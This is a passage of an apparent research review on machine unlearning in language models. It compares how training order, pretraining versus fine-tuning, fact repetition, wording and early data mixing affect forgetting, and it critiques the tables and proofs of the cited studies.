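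The experiment also avoids some of the confounds in pretraining comparisons. Every stage started with a fresh optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so an early forget set didn't get larger weight updates than a late one. There was no weight decay, so only later training could weaken what the model had learned from an early forget set. However, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices alongside a model's frozen weights, so these stages changed the models much less freely than pretraining would.

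Each model was then trained for one pass over the forget set (about 35 updates) with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The forget score below is the drop in the average log-probability of the stock phrase and 20 rephrasings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Model and method | Forget set first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, gradient ascent | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
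| Llama 1B, NPO | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 1B, SimNPO | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 8B, NPO | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B, gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama 13B, NPO | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama 13B, SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
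| Qwen 1.5B, gradient ascent | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.5B, NPO | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 14B, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 14B, NPO | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 14B, SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

For Llama 8B under gradient ascent, the score was 14.9 when the forget set came first and 2.9 when it came last. If these scores are natural logarithms, unlearning divided the typical probability of the phrases by nearly three million in the first case and by about 18 in the second.

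In 13 of the 15 rows, forgetting was slowest when the forget set came last. Yu and colleagues report one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO, and note that its score with the forget set last was still below that model's average. Their table also shows a second exception, Qwen 14B with SimNPO, which scored 0.99 with the forget set last, well above its scores with the forget set first or second and slightly above its average.

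Older material is not always easier to unlearn. Apart from the last column, the table has no regular pattern. Under gradient ascent, Llama 8B forgot fastest when the forget set came first, Qwen 1.5B when it came second, and Qwen 14B when it came third. Qwen 14B hardly forgot at all when the forget set came first, even though three other stages had followed it. Knowing whether other training stages came between learning and unlearning therefore helps predict the speed of unlearning, but knowing how many came between does not.

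Most of these entries come from one run each. The researchers repeated the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four random seeds and found that models with the same training order stayed close for the first few updates, then spread apart. The linear theory predicts this, since unlearning amplifies differences from any source. The early updates are therefore better evidence about the effect of order than the final scores, and the recency effect was already visible in those updates.

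Other settings changed the size of the effect more than its direction. With NPO on Qwen 1.5B, the recency effect appeared at every learning rate the researchers tried, from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In the Llama comparison, it appeared only at the larger rates. The effect also persisted when the researchers switched to a cosine learning-rate schedule, which seemed to make Qwen 1.5B even more sensitive to order.

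### Damage to other abilities

Yu and colleagues also found that unlearning changed the models' accuracy on school mathematics, and that the change varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Under gradient ascent, Qwen 14B gained 6 points when the forget set came first and lost 22 when it came third. Llama 13B gained accuracy wherever the forget set was placed, by between 12 and 36 points. The gains may have occurred because learning the stock replies had interfered with the mathematical answers, and unlearning them removed some of the interference.

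Slower forgetting often came with less damage, but the models had forgotten different amounts when the researchers compared them, so this doesn't show that a forget set placed last is easier to remove cleanly. For Llama 8B under gradient ascent, the last-position model had a forget score of 2.92, and its average log-likelihood on the invented-author answers had shifted by 0.67. Under NPO, the second- and third-position models had forget scores of 2.21 and 3.45, with shifts of 0.55 and 0.78. The last-position model falls almost exactly on the line between them. This comparison mixes two methods, but it suggests that for Llama 8B, order changed how fast unlearning went without changing how much damage came with a given amount of forgetting.

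Qwen 1.5B is a clear counterexample, so developers can't assume that slow unlearning does little damage to other knowledge. When the forget set came last in training, gradient ascent produced a forget score of only 0.55, yet accuracy on mathematics fell by 55 points. When the forget set came second, the score was 10.08 and accuracy fell by less than a point. At a higher learning rate, the model trained on the forget set last again forgot slowest and had the most damage to its retained knowledge.

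The table has another pattern that the researchers don't discuss. In 13 of 15 cases, the likelihood of the invented-author answers shifted most when the forget set came third, immediately after the model had learned those answers. But unlearning didn't consistently do the most harm to whatever the model had learned just before the forget set. For mathematics, placing the forget set straight afterwards hurt accuracy most in only two of 15 cases.

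### Why is recently learned material slow to unlearn?

Part of the answer is that a model's errors are small on material it has just learned. Imagine that a prompt has a short list of possible replies, each with a score $z_j$, and that the model turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_j$ with the usual softmax function. If gradient ascent could adjust the scores directly, one step against reply $u$ would change them by

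$$\Delta z_u = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_u), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi_j \ \text{ for every other reply } j$$

A reply with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of $0.01\eta$, and one at 0.5 gets a push fifty times larger. Later training usually lowers the probability of earlier replies, so unlearning starts faster on them. NPO has the same slow start as gradient ascent because the model is identical to the reference model at the first step, which makes the two gradients equal. SimNPO multiplies the gradient by a factor that increases with the probability of the reply, which should offset some of the difference. That might be why both exceptions to the recency effect involve SimNPO, though the Llama models showed the effect with SimNPO too.

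Small errors can't be the whole explanation. In the linear theory, changes in the forget-set errors depend only on the data, the step size and the starting errors, so two linear models with the same starting errors would unlearn at the same speed, whatever their histories. Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama 1B and Llama 8B models that had nearly identical starting predictions on both the forget set and the retained data but still diverged during unlearning. Earlier research had treated the starting likelihood of a response as the main influence on how fast a model unlearns it.

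The models' predictions matched on average, but they may have differed on individual replies. One model might be moderately sure of every reply, while another is nearly certain of most and unsure of a few, which would make those few easier to begin unlearning. The models may also have differed in sensitivity, which Eichin and colleagues measured in Pythia. In a neural network, unlike a linear model, sensitivity depends on the current parameters as well as the input, and therefore on everything the network has learned so far. Repeating the measurement on models that differ only in the order of their training stages could test this.

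Yu and colleagues suggest that a model may be more thoroughly optimized for what it learned last, because the learning rate falls toward the end of training. But in their experiments, every stage had its own schedule that ended with a drop in the learning rate, and the last stage differed only in having no training after it. They list the cause of the recency effect as a question for further work on their project page.

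### Forgetting a wording or forgetting the reply

The formula for the scores also means that lowering the probability of one reply raises the scores of the others in proportion to how likely they already are. If the unwanted reply has a probability of 0.9, a paraphrase of it 0.08 and an unrelated reply 0.02, the paraphrase's score rises four times as much as the unrelated reply's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect, a term they borrow from research on fine-tuning. They argue that it explains why models often stop giving one wording of an answer and start giving another.

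Their example comes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about the invented authors. Asked what language one author wrote in, the model originally replied that she typically wrote her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it still gave the same answer in different words, "She mainly writes in English." The scores nonetheless indicated forgetting, because the probability of the original reply fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap between the model's reply and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Gradient ascent on the same model brought every score to zero, but only because the model repeated the word "always" over and over. High forget scores like those of Llama 8B therefore need checking against actual replies.

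The squeezing effect may also explain Qwen 14B's negative scores, which mean that the phrases became more likely on average. Only one of the 21 phrases in the score was unlearned, so increases in the likelihood of the rephrasings could outweigh its decline.

Yu and colleagues tested whether training order also affects the result of unlearning. They used 40 prompts, each with three replies: a target wording, a paraphrase of it and a reply with a different meaning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of reply in a separate stage, producing one model for each of the six possible orders. They then ran gradient ascent on the target wording alone for 20 passes. They called the forgetting deep if the paraphrase became less likely along with the target, and superficial if only the target did.

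| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Paraphrase | Different reply | Deep |
| Target | Different reply | Paraphrase | Deep |
| Different reply | Target | Paraphrase | Superficial |
| Paraphrase | Target | Different reply | Superficial |
| Different reply | Paraphrase | Target | Superficial |
| Paraphrase | Different reply | Target | Superficial |

The outcomes began to differ after about five passes, and the differences were clear by the tenth. Only the two orders that began with the target wording led to deep forgetting.

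The most recent training stage didn't determine the outcome. Two of the orders end with the paraphrase, but one led to deep forgetting and the other to superficial forgetting. They differ only in whether the target or the different reply came first. The two orders that end with the different reply split in the same way. The squeezing effect alone doesn't predict this, since one would expect a paraphrase learned last to start out likely and absorb the probability that the target loses. Something from earlier in training must have persisted through the final stage.

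This intriguing result comes from a very small experiment, with one model, one unlearning method and 40 prompts. If chance alone had determined which two of the six orders showed deep forgetting, the probability that both had the target in the same position would have been one in five. The position effect needs to be tested on more models before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it would matter a lot for hazardous knowledge, because a model that forgets only one wording of a dangerous answer can still give the answer with different wording.

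Even deep forgetting covers only paraphrases the model had learned explicitly. Neither experiment included a relearning test, so a model that forgot quickly might also recover quickly. The researchers also didn't examine which parameters held the replies, so their results show how easily unlearning suppresses a behaviour but not where the model stores it. The forget sets consisted of response behaviours learned during fine-tuning, and unlearning may work differently on facts learned during pretraining, which the next section covers.

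### What else would an unlearning method need to know?

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, needing no knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. This is broader than what they proved, since the theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models and the experiments cover three related methods. The AB and BA models in the example above have different parameters, so a more sophisticated method could in principle detect the difference and treat them differently.

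Even a clever unlearning method would not always be enough, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose B had instead taught the model to output 5 for the input $(1, 0)$. Training on B would give $(5, 0)$, and training on A would then overwrite it and give $(1, 0)$, the same model as before. But the right result after removing A is now $(5, 0)$ rather than $(0, 0)$. A method that receives only the trained model and A can't determine which of the two to produce.

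Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a general result of this kind. They start from two datasets that produce the same model but would produce different models if retrained without the forget set, whereas Yu and colleagues start from one dataset that produces different models. A method given only the model and the forget set must treat both of Radić and colleagues' datasets identically, so it can't match both retrained models. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart even when the forget set is a single example.

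They also calculate how much information a model would have to store to make such removal possible. In one case, a learner finds a threshold on a line by storing the leftmost positive example. If someone deletes that example, the correct new threshold is the next positive example, which the learner has discarded. If each training example can take any of 1,024 positions, the stored threshold carries 10 bits of information about the data, but supporting exact removal of up to 100 examples requires at least 1,000 bits. With ridge regression, the type of training in Yu and colleagues' theorem, some datasets always produce fitted parameters of zero, which contain no information about what should remain after a deletion.

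These results don't rule out unlearning from the forget set alone in every model. A learner that stored its whole training set could always do it, and large language models do memorize a good deal of theirs. But it is unknown whether they retain the right information in a form that an unlearning method could use. Radić and colleagues have not applied their bounds to such models.

One remedy is to give the method some of the retained data, as developers do when they add a retain term to gradient ascent. Yu and colleagues object that the amount needed tends to grow with the variety of what the model should keep, which is enormous for a general-purpose model. Their results don't cover methods that use retained data, or training that prepares for removal in advance, which a later section discusses. Developers can also choose the order of the unlearning steps. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial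 Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a forget set in successive parts made it harder to recover the whole set by retraining on one part.

An unlearning method could also use the training history. Developers know the order in which they trained their own models, and some of that order may be readable from the model itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a trace of training order in a model's activations and showed that the model could use this information when they fine-tuned it to do so. An unlearning method might use such a trace to estimate how recently the model learned the forget set and adjust its step size, which would help with the recency effect. The trace would not help in the modified example, because B came first in both versions of the history and the method lacks the content of B, which training on A erased.

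## Is knowledge from pretraining harder to unlearn than knowledge added later?

Researchers often test unlearning on facts they have just added to a model by fine-tuning, but models usually pick up hazardous knowledge in pretraining. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts benchmarks by this difference. In TOFU, the model learns about invented authors through fine-tuning, while WMDP tests hazardous knowledge that the pretrained model already has. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that take images as well as text, six of which use knowledge added by fine-tuning. If pretrained knowledge is harder to remove, results on benchmarks that use fine-tuned knowledge overstate how well unlearning would work on it.

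In most direct comparisons, removing pretrained knowledge is slower or does more damage than removing knowledge added later. But pretrained facts have usually appeared in training far more often, in more wordings and alongside more material worth keeping, so the timing itself may not be the cause.

### Celebrities and invented people

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, made an early comparison between unlearning knowledge from pretraining and unlearning knowledge added by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented authors and collected questions about celebrities that the model could already answer. They then made the model unlearn what it knew about 20 people of each kind, one at a time, using 20 questions per person and five methods.

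Their main finding is about damage to other knowledge rather than the speed of forgetting. When they made the model unlearn a celebrity, its knowledge of other people declined at about the same rate as the rest of its knowledge. When they made it unlearn an invented author, three of the five methods damaged its knowledge of the other invented authors more than anything it had learned in pretraining.

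In a related experiment on the chat version of the model, gradient ascent on one invented author lowered the word overlap with correct answers from 0.98 to 0.64 for the other invented authors. The overlap fell less on two sets of general questions, from 0.86 to 0.71 and from 0.88 to 0.86. Facts from the same fine-tuning run therefore seem fragile as a group, which could make any one of them look easy to unlearn.

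Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, found a much larger difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it on 100 invented people and unlearned 50 of them. Separately, they unlearned 20 celebrities whom the original model already knew well. Accuracy on the unlearned people fell in both cases. But unlearning the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

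The celebrity experiment removed fewer people, so the number of people can't explain this gap, but the choice of trainable parameters might. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA adapters for the invented people but not for the celebrities. If the celebrity experiment changed all the weights, that alone could have caused much of the damage. This choice made a large difference in another of their comparisons, where gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when it could update only the language model. When it could also update the matrix that connects the image encoder to the language model, the score fell only to 71.1.

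### Real and invented faces and landmarks

Chew and colleagues matched the two conditions more closely. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and added the invented material to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by fine-tuning. They then unlearned each set with the same settings. With NPO, performance on the fine-tuned material dropped sharply during the first pass over the data, while performance on the pretrained material declined much more slowly over eight passes. The difference was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others made the model collapse.

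These curves cover only questions that come with an image, which a model can fail because it no longer connects the picture with the name. This happened when Chew and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of real people and things from Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question included a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when it gave the name instead. Losing this connection could explain part of the rapid collapse on invented faces.

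They also offer a proof that removing pretrained knowledge requires a larger parameter change than removing knowledge added by fine-tuning. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters before fine-tuning. Returning to $\theta_0$ removes everything that fine-tuning added, and the change is zero if it is measured from $\theta_0$. A pretrained fact is already in $\theta_0$, so removing it requires moving the parameters away from $\theta_0$.

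Suppose the score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, and that moving the parameters a distance of 1 can lower it by at most $K$. The parameters then have to move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that a move of this kind can improve the retained knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ but always carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The net loss of retained knowledge is then at least

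$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2K$.

The bound assumes that the penalty applies to a move in any direction, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A network with billions of parameters probably has many directions that hardly affect the retained knowledge, and the bound no longer applies if the forgetting can happen along one of them.

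The other half of the proof is true but has little to do with fine-tuning itself, because returning to $\theta_0$ just means reloading an old checkpoint. A developer could also reload a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, and would lose whatever the model had learned since. Returning to $\theta_0$ likewise loses anything useful the model learned during fine-tuning, and the proof doesn't account for that loss.

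### The same facts with and without fine-tuning

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) used the same facts to test both pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge, which avoided comparing famous people with invented ones. Their benchmark, DUET (DUAL in the version titled *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*), has 28,600 facts from the public database Wikidata. Llama-3.1-8B could already answer questions about all of them reasonably well. They compared the released model with a copy they fine-tuned on all of these facts.

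They then unlearned either the rarest or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities, judging popularity by the number of Wikipedia links. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1, after two passes over the forget set.

| Forget set and method | Released model: forget | Released model: retain | Fine-tuned copy: forget | Fine-tuned copy: retain |
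|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, before unlearning | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Rare, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Rare, NPO | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Popular, before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Popular, gradient ascent with retain term | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
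| Popular, NPO | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the forget data first gives 10–50% higher retention. For rare facts, the fine-tuned copy's retain score is 19–30% higher than the released model's. Part of this advantage existed before unlearning, because the fine-tuning also covered the retain set and raised the score there from 0.87 to 0.99. The higher starting score doesn't explain the whole difference, since under gradient ascent the released model lost 0.15 on the retain set while forgetting 0.22 of the target, whereas the fine-tuned copy lost 0.06 while forgetting 0.64.

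For popular facts, the released model's word-overlap score went up, which the researchers interpret as the model relearning the facts it was supposed to forget. I doubt this, because gradient ascent lowered accuracy on those facts from 0.92 to 0.80, as judged by another language model. More likely, the model forgot a little and began to word its answers more like the reference answers, which would raise the overlap.

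The pattern also didn't hold well in Gemma-7B. For popular facts, gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the released model's score from 0.70 to 0.14, and NPO lowered it to 0.43, but the fine-tuned copy stayed above 0.96 with either method. So fine-tuning on the forget data first can also make unlearning fail.

The larger problem for the question of timing is that both models had learned the facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning only trained one copy on them again, in the question format that the researchers later used for unlearning. The comparison therefore tests the effect of repeating facts late in training rather than learning them late for the first time.

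Borisiuk and colleagues also found that unlearning changed the activations more in the fine-tuned Llama model than in the released one. They describe this as sharper localization of the forgetting, but the measurement averages over all layers, so it can't show where either model stored the facts.

### How often a fact appears

Facts that a model learns well in pretraining tend to be ones that appear many times in the data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested the effect of repetition separately from that of timing. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 biographies of invented people. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. Training used the texts in random order, so no group came systematically earlier or later.

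The researchers then unlearned questions and answers about either the repeated group or a group without extra copies. Repetition made little difference to how well unlearning suppressed the answers to questions. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% in both cases. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the repeated group.

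This gap appeared at every model size, and larger models kept more of the biographies after they had stopped answering questions. The exception was training the model to reply "I don't know", which left biography completion above 98% for both groups. The researchers wrote each copy of a biography from randomly chosen templates, so the repeated biographies also came in more wordings. The experiment therefore measures repetition with varied wording, which is probably closer than exact repetition to how facts recur in pretraining.

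Krishnan and colleagues found the same tendency for real facts in OLMo-7B. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared near each other in the pretraining data. For example, China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. In all three datasets, the median count for the frequent group was more than 100 times the median for the rare group.

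Unlearning lowered accuracy less on frequent facts than on less frequent ones, for the same damage to other abilities. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent answer, its score for recognizing that answer as true stayed above 99%. These results are only correlational, because famous facts also have more connections to other knowledge. The experiment with invented biographies makes it more credible that repetition itself helps make facts harder to unlearn.

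In DUET, gradient ascent suppressed popular facts more than rare ones in the fine-tuned Llama model. This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-2 experiment, because Borisiuk and colleagues tested the Llama model on the same questions they had used for unlearning. In the GPT-2 experiment, too, frequent facts showed no special resistance on questions like those. They were more resistant only on a different kind of text.

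### Wording and shared passages

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) varied how the training text presented the same facts. They fine-tuned all the parameters of three models (2 billion to 8 billion in size) on facts about invented people. They trained some models on a single description of each fact and others on three paraphrases.

The unlearning score was the area under a curve that plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived against how much of the target knowledge survived. An area of 0.5 means that both declined at the same rate, so the method wasn't selective. An area of 1 would mean that the target knowledge disappeared before any of the other knowledge declined.

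Training on several paraphrases gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons, although the score above rose by only about 0.03 on average. This is a little surprising because paraphrases also teach a fact more thoroughly. In Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the right answer in a new wording was 0.68 after training on three paraphrases and 0.47 after training on one description.

A well-known fact usually appears in many more wordings in pretraining data than in a fine-tuning set. If the result carries over, this variety should make the fact slightly easier to unlearn, so it can't explain why pretrained knowledge is hard to remove.

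A better explanation may be that the facts were learned from shared passages. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on short biographies, each combining all the facts about one person, and then tried to remove 100 of the dataset's 862 facts, chosen at random. Most of the scores were close to 0.5. The unlearning methods could hardly remove one fact about a person without also removing the others in the same biography.

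The researchers tried two ways of separating the facts to remove from the facts to keep. In one, the forget set included everything about 12 people, so that no passage mixed the two kinds of facts, and the scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13. The unmixed passages may not be the only cause, since removing all the facts about one person could be easier than removing scattered facts about many people.

The other change gives better evidence. It kept the original 100 facts and their grouping into passages, but turned each passage into a list of separate sentences with one fact in each. The scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14.

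Ordinary web pages and textbooks resemble the biographies much more than the lists, while a fine-tuning set of questions and answers usually gives each fact its own example. This difference could explain much of the extra damage from removing pretrained knowledge. It would also make hazardous knowledge especially hard to remove, because a microbiology textbook can discuss dangerous and useful facts in the same paragraph. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so it is not yet known whether one paragraph has this much influence among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

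### The checkpoint at which unlearning starts

The length of training can also matter. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later generalizes well. They trained image classifiers and compared unlearning from a checkpoint before this transition with unlearning from one after it, at around step 500,000.

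One test tried to make the network forget 15% of the pictures in two categories (the forget set). It used SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. At the early checkpoint, accuracy on the forget set fell only from 86% to 85%. At the late checkpoint, it fell from 100% to 79%, close to the network's 82% on pictures it had never seen, and accuracy on the retain set fell from 100% to 90%.

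A possible reason is that the forget set and the retain set had almost identical gradients in the early network, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, so any step that harmed performance on one would also harm performance on the other. In the late network, the similarity was 0.43. However, the early network had memorized much less about individual pictures, so it had less to unlearn.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. Liang and Li fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU for 100 passes. The model as a whole never grokked, so they compared examples within the one finished model. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss barely fell after the twentieth pass, and "ungrokked" if it fell by more than 0.5.

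Removing 50 examples by gradient ascent lowered a measure of how easily someone could extract the answers from 0.597 to 0.344 for examples learned early, and to 0.518 for those learned later. The measure fell more for the early examples with all six methods and all four sizes of forget set, though the difference was small with RMU.

But a low loss on a training example shows only that the model has learned it, not that the model generalizes from it. The researchers also didn't control which examples the model learned early, so those examples may have been shorter or more predictable, and easier to unlearn for the same reason. Their table also gives the same starting scores for both groups, although the groups contain different examples, so it isn't clear that both were equally easy to extract before unlearning.

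Even the image experiment concerns the length of training rather than data order. Both checkpoints were trained repeatedly on the same pictures, so neither picture set counts as early or late. The experiment does suggest that comparing a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one could confuse the effect of a fact's age with the effect of the whole network's state.

### Why the recency effect seems to contradict these results

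Yu and colleagues found that a forget set was usually slowest to unlearn when the model had just learned it, but in most of the comparisons above, recently added knowledge is easier to remove. Other factors that changed along with the timing explain most of this contradiction.

| Comparison | Same facts? | Same number of readings? | Same training text? | Result for later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
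| Yu and colleagues: one stage placed early or late in fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually slower to unlearn |
| Borisiuk and colleagues: pretraining with or without further fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | Easier in Llama, mixed in Gemma |
| Chew and colleagues: real or invented faces and landmarks | No | No | No | Faster to unlearn |
| Kawakami and colleagues: celebrities or invented people | No | No | No | Much less general damage |
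| Ma and colleagues: celebrities or invented authors | No | No | No | More fragile as a group |

Yu and colleagues came close to varying position alone. The other comparisons mix the effect of position with those of fame, repetition and shared passages. Yu and colleagues moved the forget set only within fine-tuning, so the recency effect may not apply between pretraining and fine-tuning. If it does, position would make the fine-tuned facts harder to unlearn, and the other differences would have to be large enough to outweigh it.

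Adapters may account for some of the remaining difference. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $W_0$ stays frozen and $BA$ is the adapter. If unlearning continues to train the same adapter, it can remove fine-tuned knowledge by shrinking $BA$ toward zero. It can't remove a pretrained fact this way, because the fact is in $W_0$, so $BA$ has to learn a correction that cancels it.

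Chew and colleagues used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, and they warn that training all the weights may give different results. Yu and colleagues used adapters to teach the forget set to every version of their model, so old and new knowledge didn't differ in this way.

A clean test would randomly split invented facts into two groups, adding one near the end of pretraining and the other during fine-tuning. Both groups would have the same sentence wording, number of repetitions and learning rate, and all the weights would be trainable. For each group, the experimenters would unlearn the facts from one copy of the model right after it was trained on them, and from another copy after a fixed amount of unrelated training.

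If the delay is what matters, unlearning should be slower in both groups for the copies unlearned immediately. If pretraining itself makes knowledge harder to remove, unlearning should be harder in the pretraining group at either delay. The experimenters could then vary the number of readings and the amount of retained material in each passage to see whether these change the result more than the training stage does.

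The comparison should use models that have lost the same amount of other knowledge, and it should end with a relearning test. A model may learn one group better than the other from the same number of readings, but adding readings to even this out would make repetition a possible cause again. It would be safest to run the test both ways, once with equal readings and once with equal recall.

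## Does mixing data in early make what it teaches harder to train away?

Knowledge from pretraining often resists unlearning more than knowledge added later, but in most comparisons the two kinds also differed in repetition, wording and how well known the facts were. A cleaner experiment mixes part of a dataset into pretraining and still trains the model on that dataset afterward. The experimenters then train the model on unrelated data and measure how much it retains from the dataset. This tests whether knowledge survives ordinary further training, but not whether it survives unlearning, which targets that knowledge directly.

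### Music, then chemistry

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained each model on web text, then trained it on a smaller target dataset until its loss on unseen examples stopped falling, and finally trained it on 200 million tokens of unrelated data. (This is a different team from the Feng and colleagues who taught models facts and their implications in different orders.) Some models also got up to one full pass over the target data during pretraining, mixed in with the web text. The comparison models got only web text during pretraining.

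Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers repeated the main comparison using models with 1 billion parameters pretrained on 20 billion tokens. The target datasets had at most 300 million tokens, so a full pass took up at most about 3% of pretraining for the small models and 1.5% for the large ones. The four pipelines were music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music.

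In the music-then-chemistry pipeline, the researchers mixed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the music data into pretraining. Right after the music stage, all five versions predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the versions that had seen more music in pretraining predicted it better, whether the dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens.

A model can also forget less because it learned less of the new material. To rule this out, the researchers varied the training settings and, for each kind of pretraining, kept the runs that no other run beat on both music and chemistry. They did the same for the other pipelines. At 135 million parameters, mixing improved the trade-off between retaining old material and learning new material in all four pipelines.

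At 1 billion parameters, mixing helped in both music pipelines and with Tulu 3, a modern collection of instruction data. With FLAN, the older instruction dataset from the main experiments, it made no noticeable difference to the trade-off. The ICLR 2026 abstract *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same findings but appears to describe the same project, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

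The models with early mixing had trained on more music data in total, which could explain their advantage. The researchers therefore ran a version in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, but the split between pretraining and the music stage varied. Moving music data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage.

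The paper reports that the final music loss improved steadily as more music moved into pretraining, but also that the best share lay between the extremes. These descriptions conflict, since a steady improvement would make the full share best. Under either description, putting some of the music in pretraining beat putting none there. In an earlier version of this test, Feng's *Resistance to Forgetting* used ordinary web text as the last stage and also found much less forgetting with mixtures of only 3–4%.

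### Features that later training never touches

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. In this network, the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Consider a feature that only music text uses. Let $\beta$ be its correct strength and $\alpha$ the share of music in the training data, and suppose both weights have the same value $s$. With squared error and very small steps, the weights change at the rate

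$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\alpha\,(\beta - s^2)\,s$$

If pretraining contains no music, $\alpha$ is zero and $s$ keeps its initial value. If that value is zero, $s$ also stays at zero during the music stage, because the right-hand side is still zero. The network can then learn music only by changing features it also uses for web text and chemistry, and the chemistry stage changes those features again.

With a little music in pretraining, a small positive $s$ grows, slowly at first and then faster, until $s^2$ approaches $\beta$. In the chemistry stage, $\alpha$ is zero again, so the feature keeps its strength. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained without early mixing forgets at least as much music as one trained with it.

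This proof assumes that chemistry data never activates the music features, which is why training on chemistry leaves them intact. Real datasets overlap more than that. The researchers tested the theory's predictions by measuring losses and did not look for separate music features inside the language models, so the experiments show that knowledge mixed in early is harder to train away, but not that it is stored in a different place.

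They looked for a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B, using 50,000 examples from its instruction training. They trained the instruction-tuned model on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became at predicting each example. It worsened least on examples that the original pretrained model had predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, forgetting was about four times smaller for those the pretrained model had also predicted well. This is only a correlation, and a model can predict an example well without having read anything like it.

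### Repeating specialised data throughout pretraining

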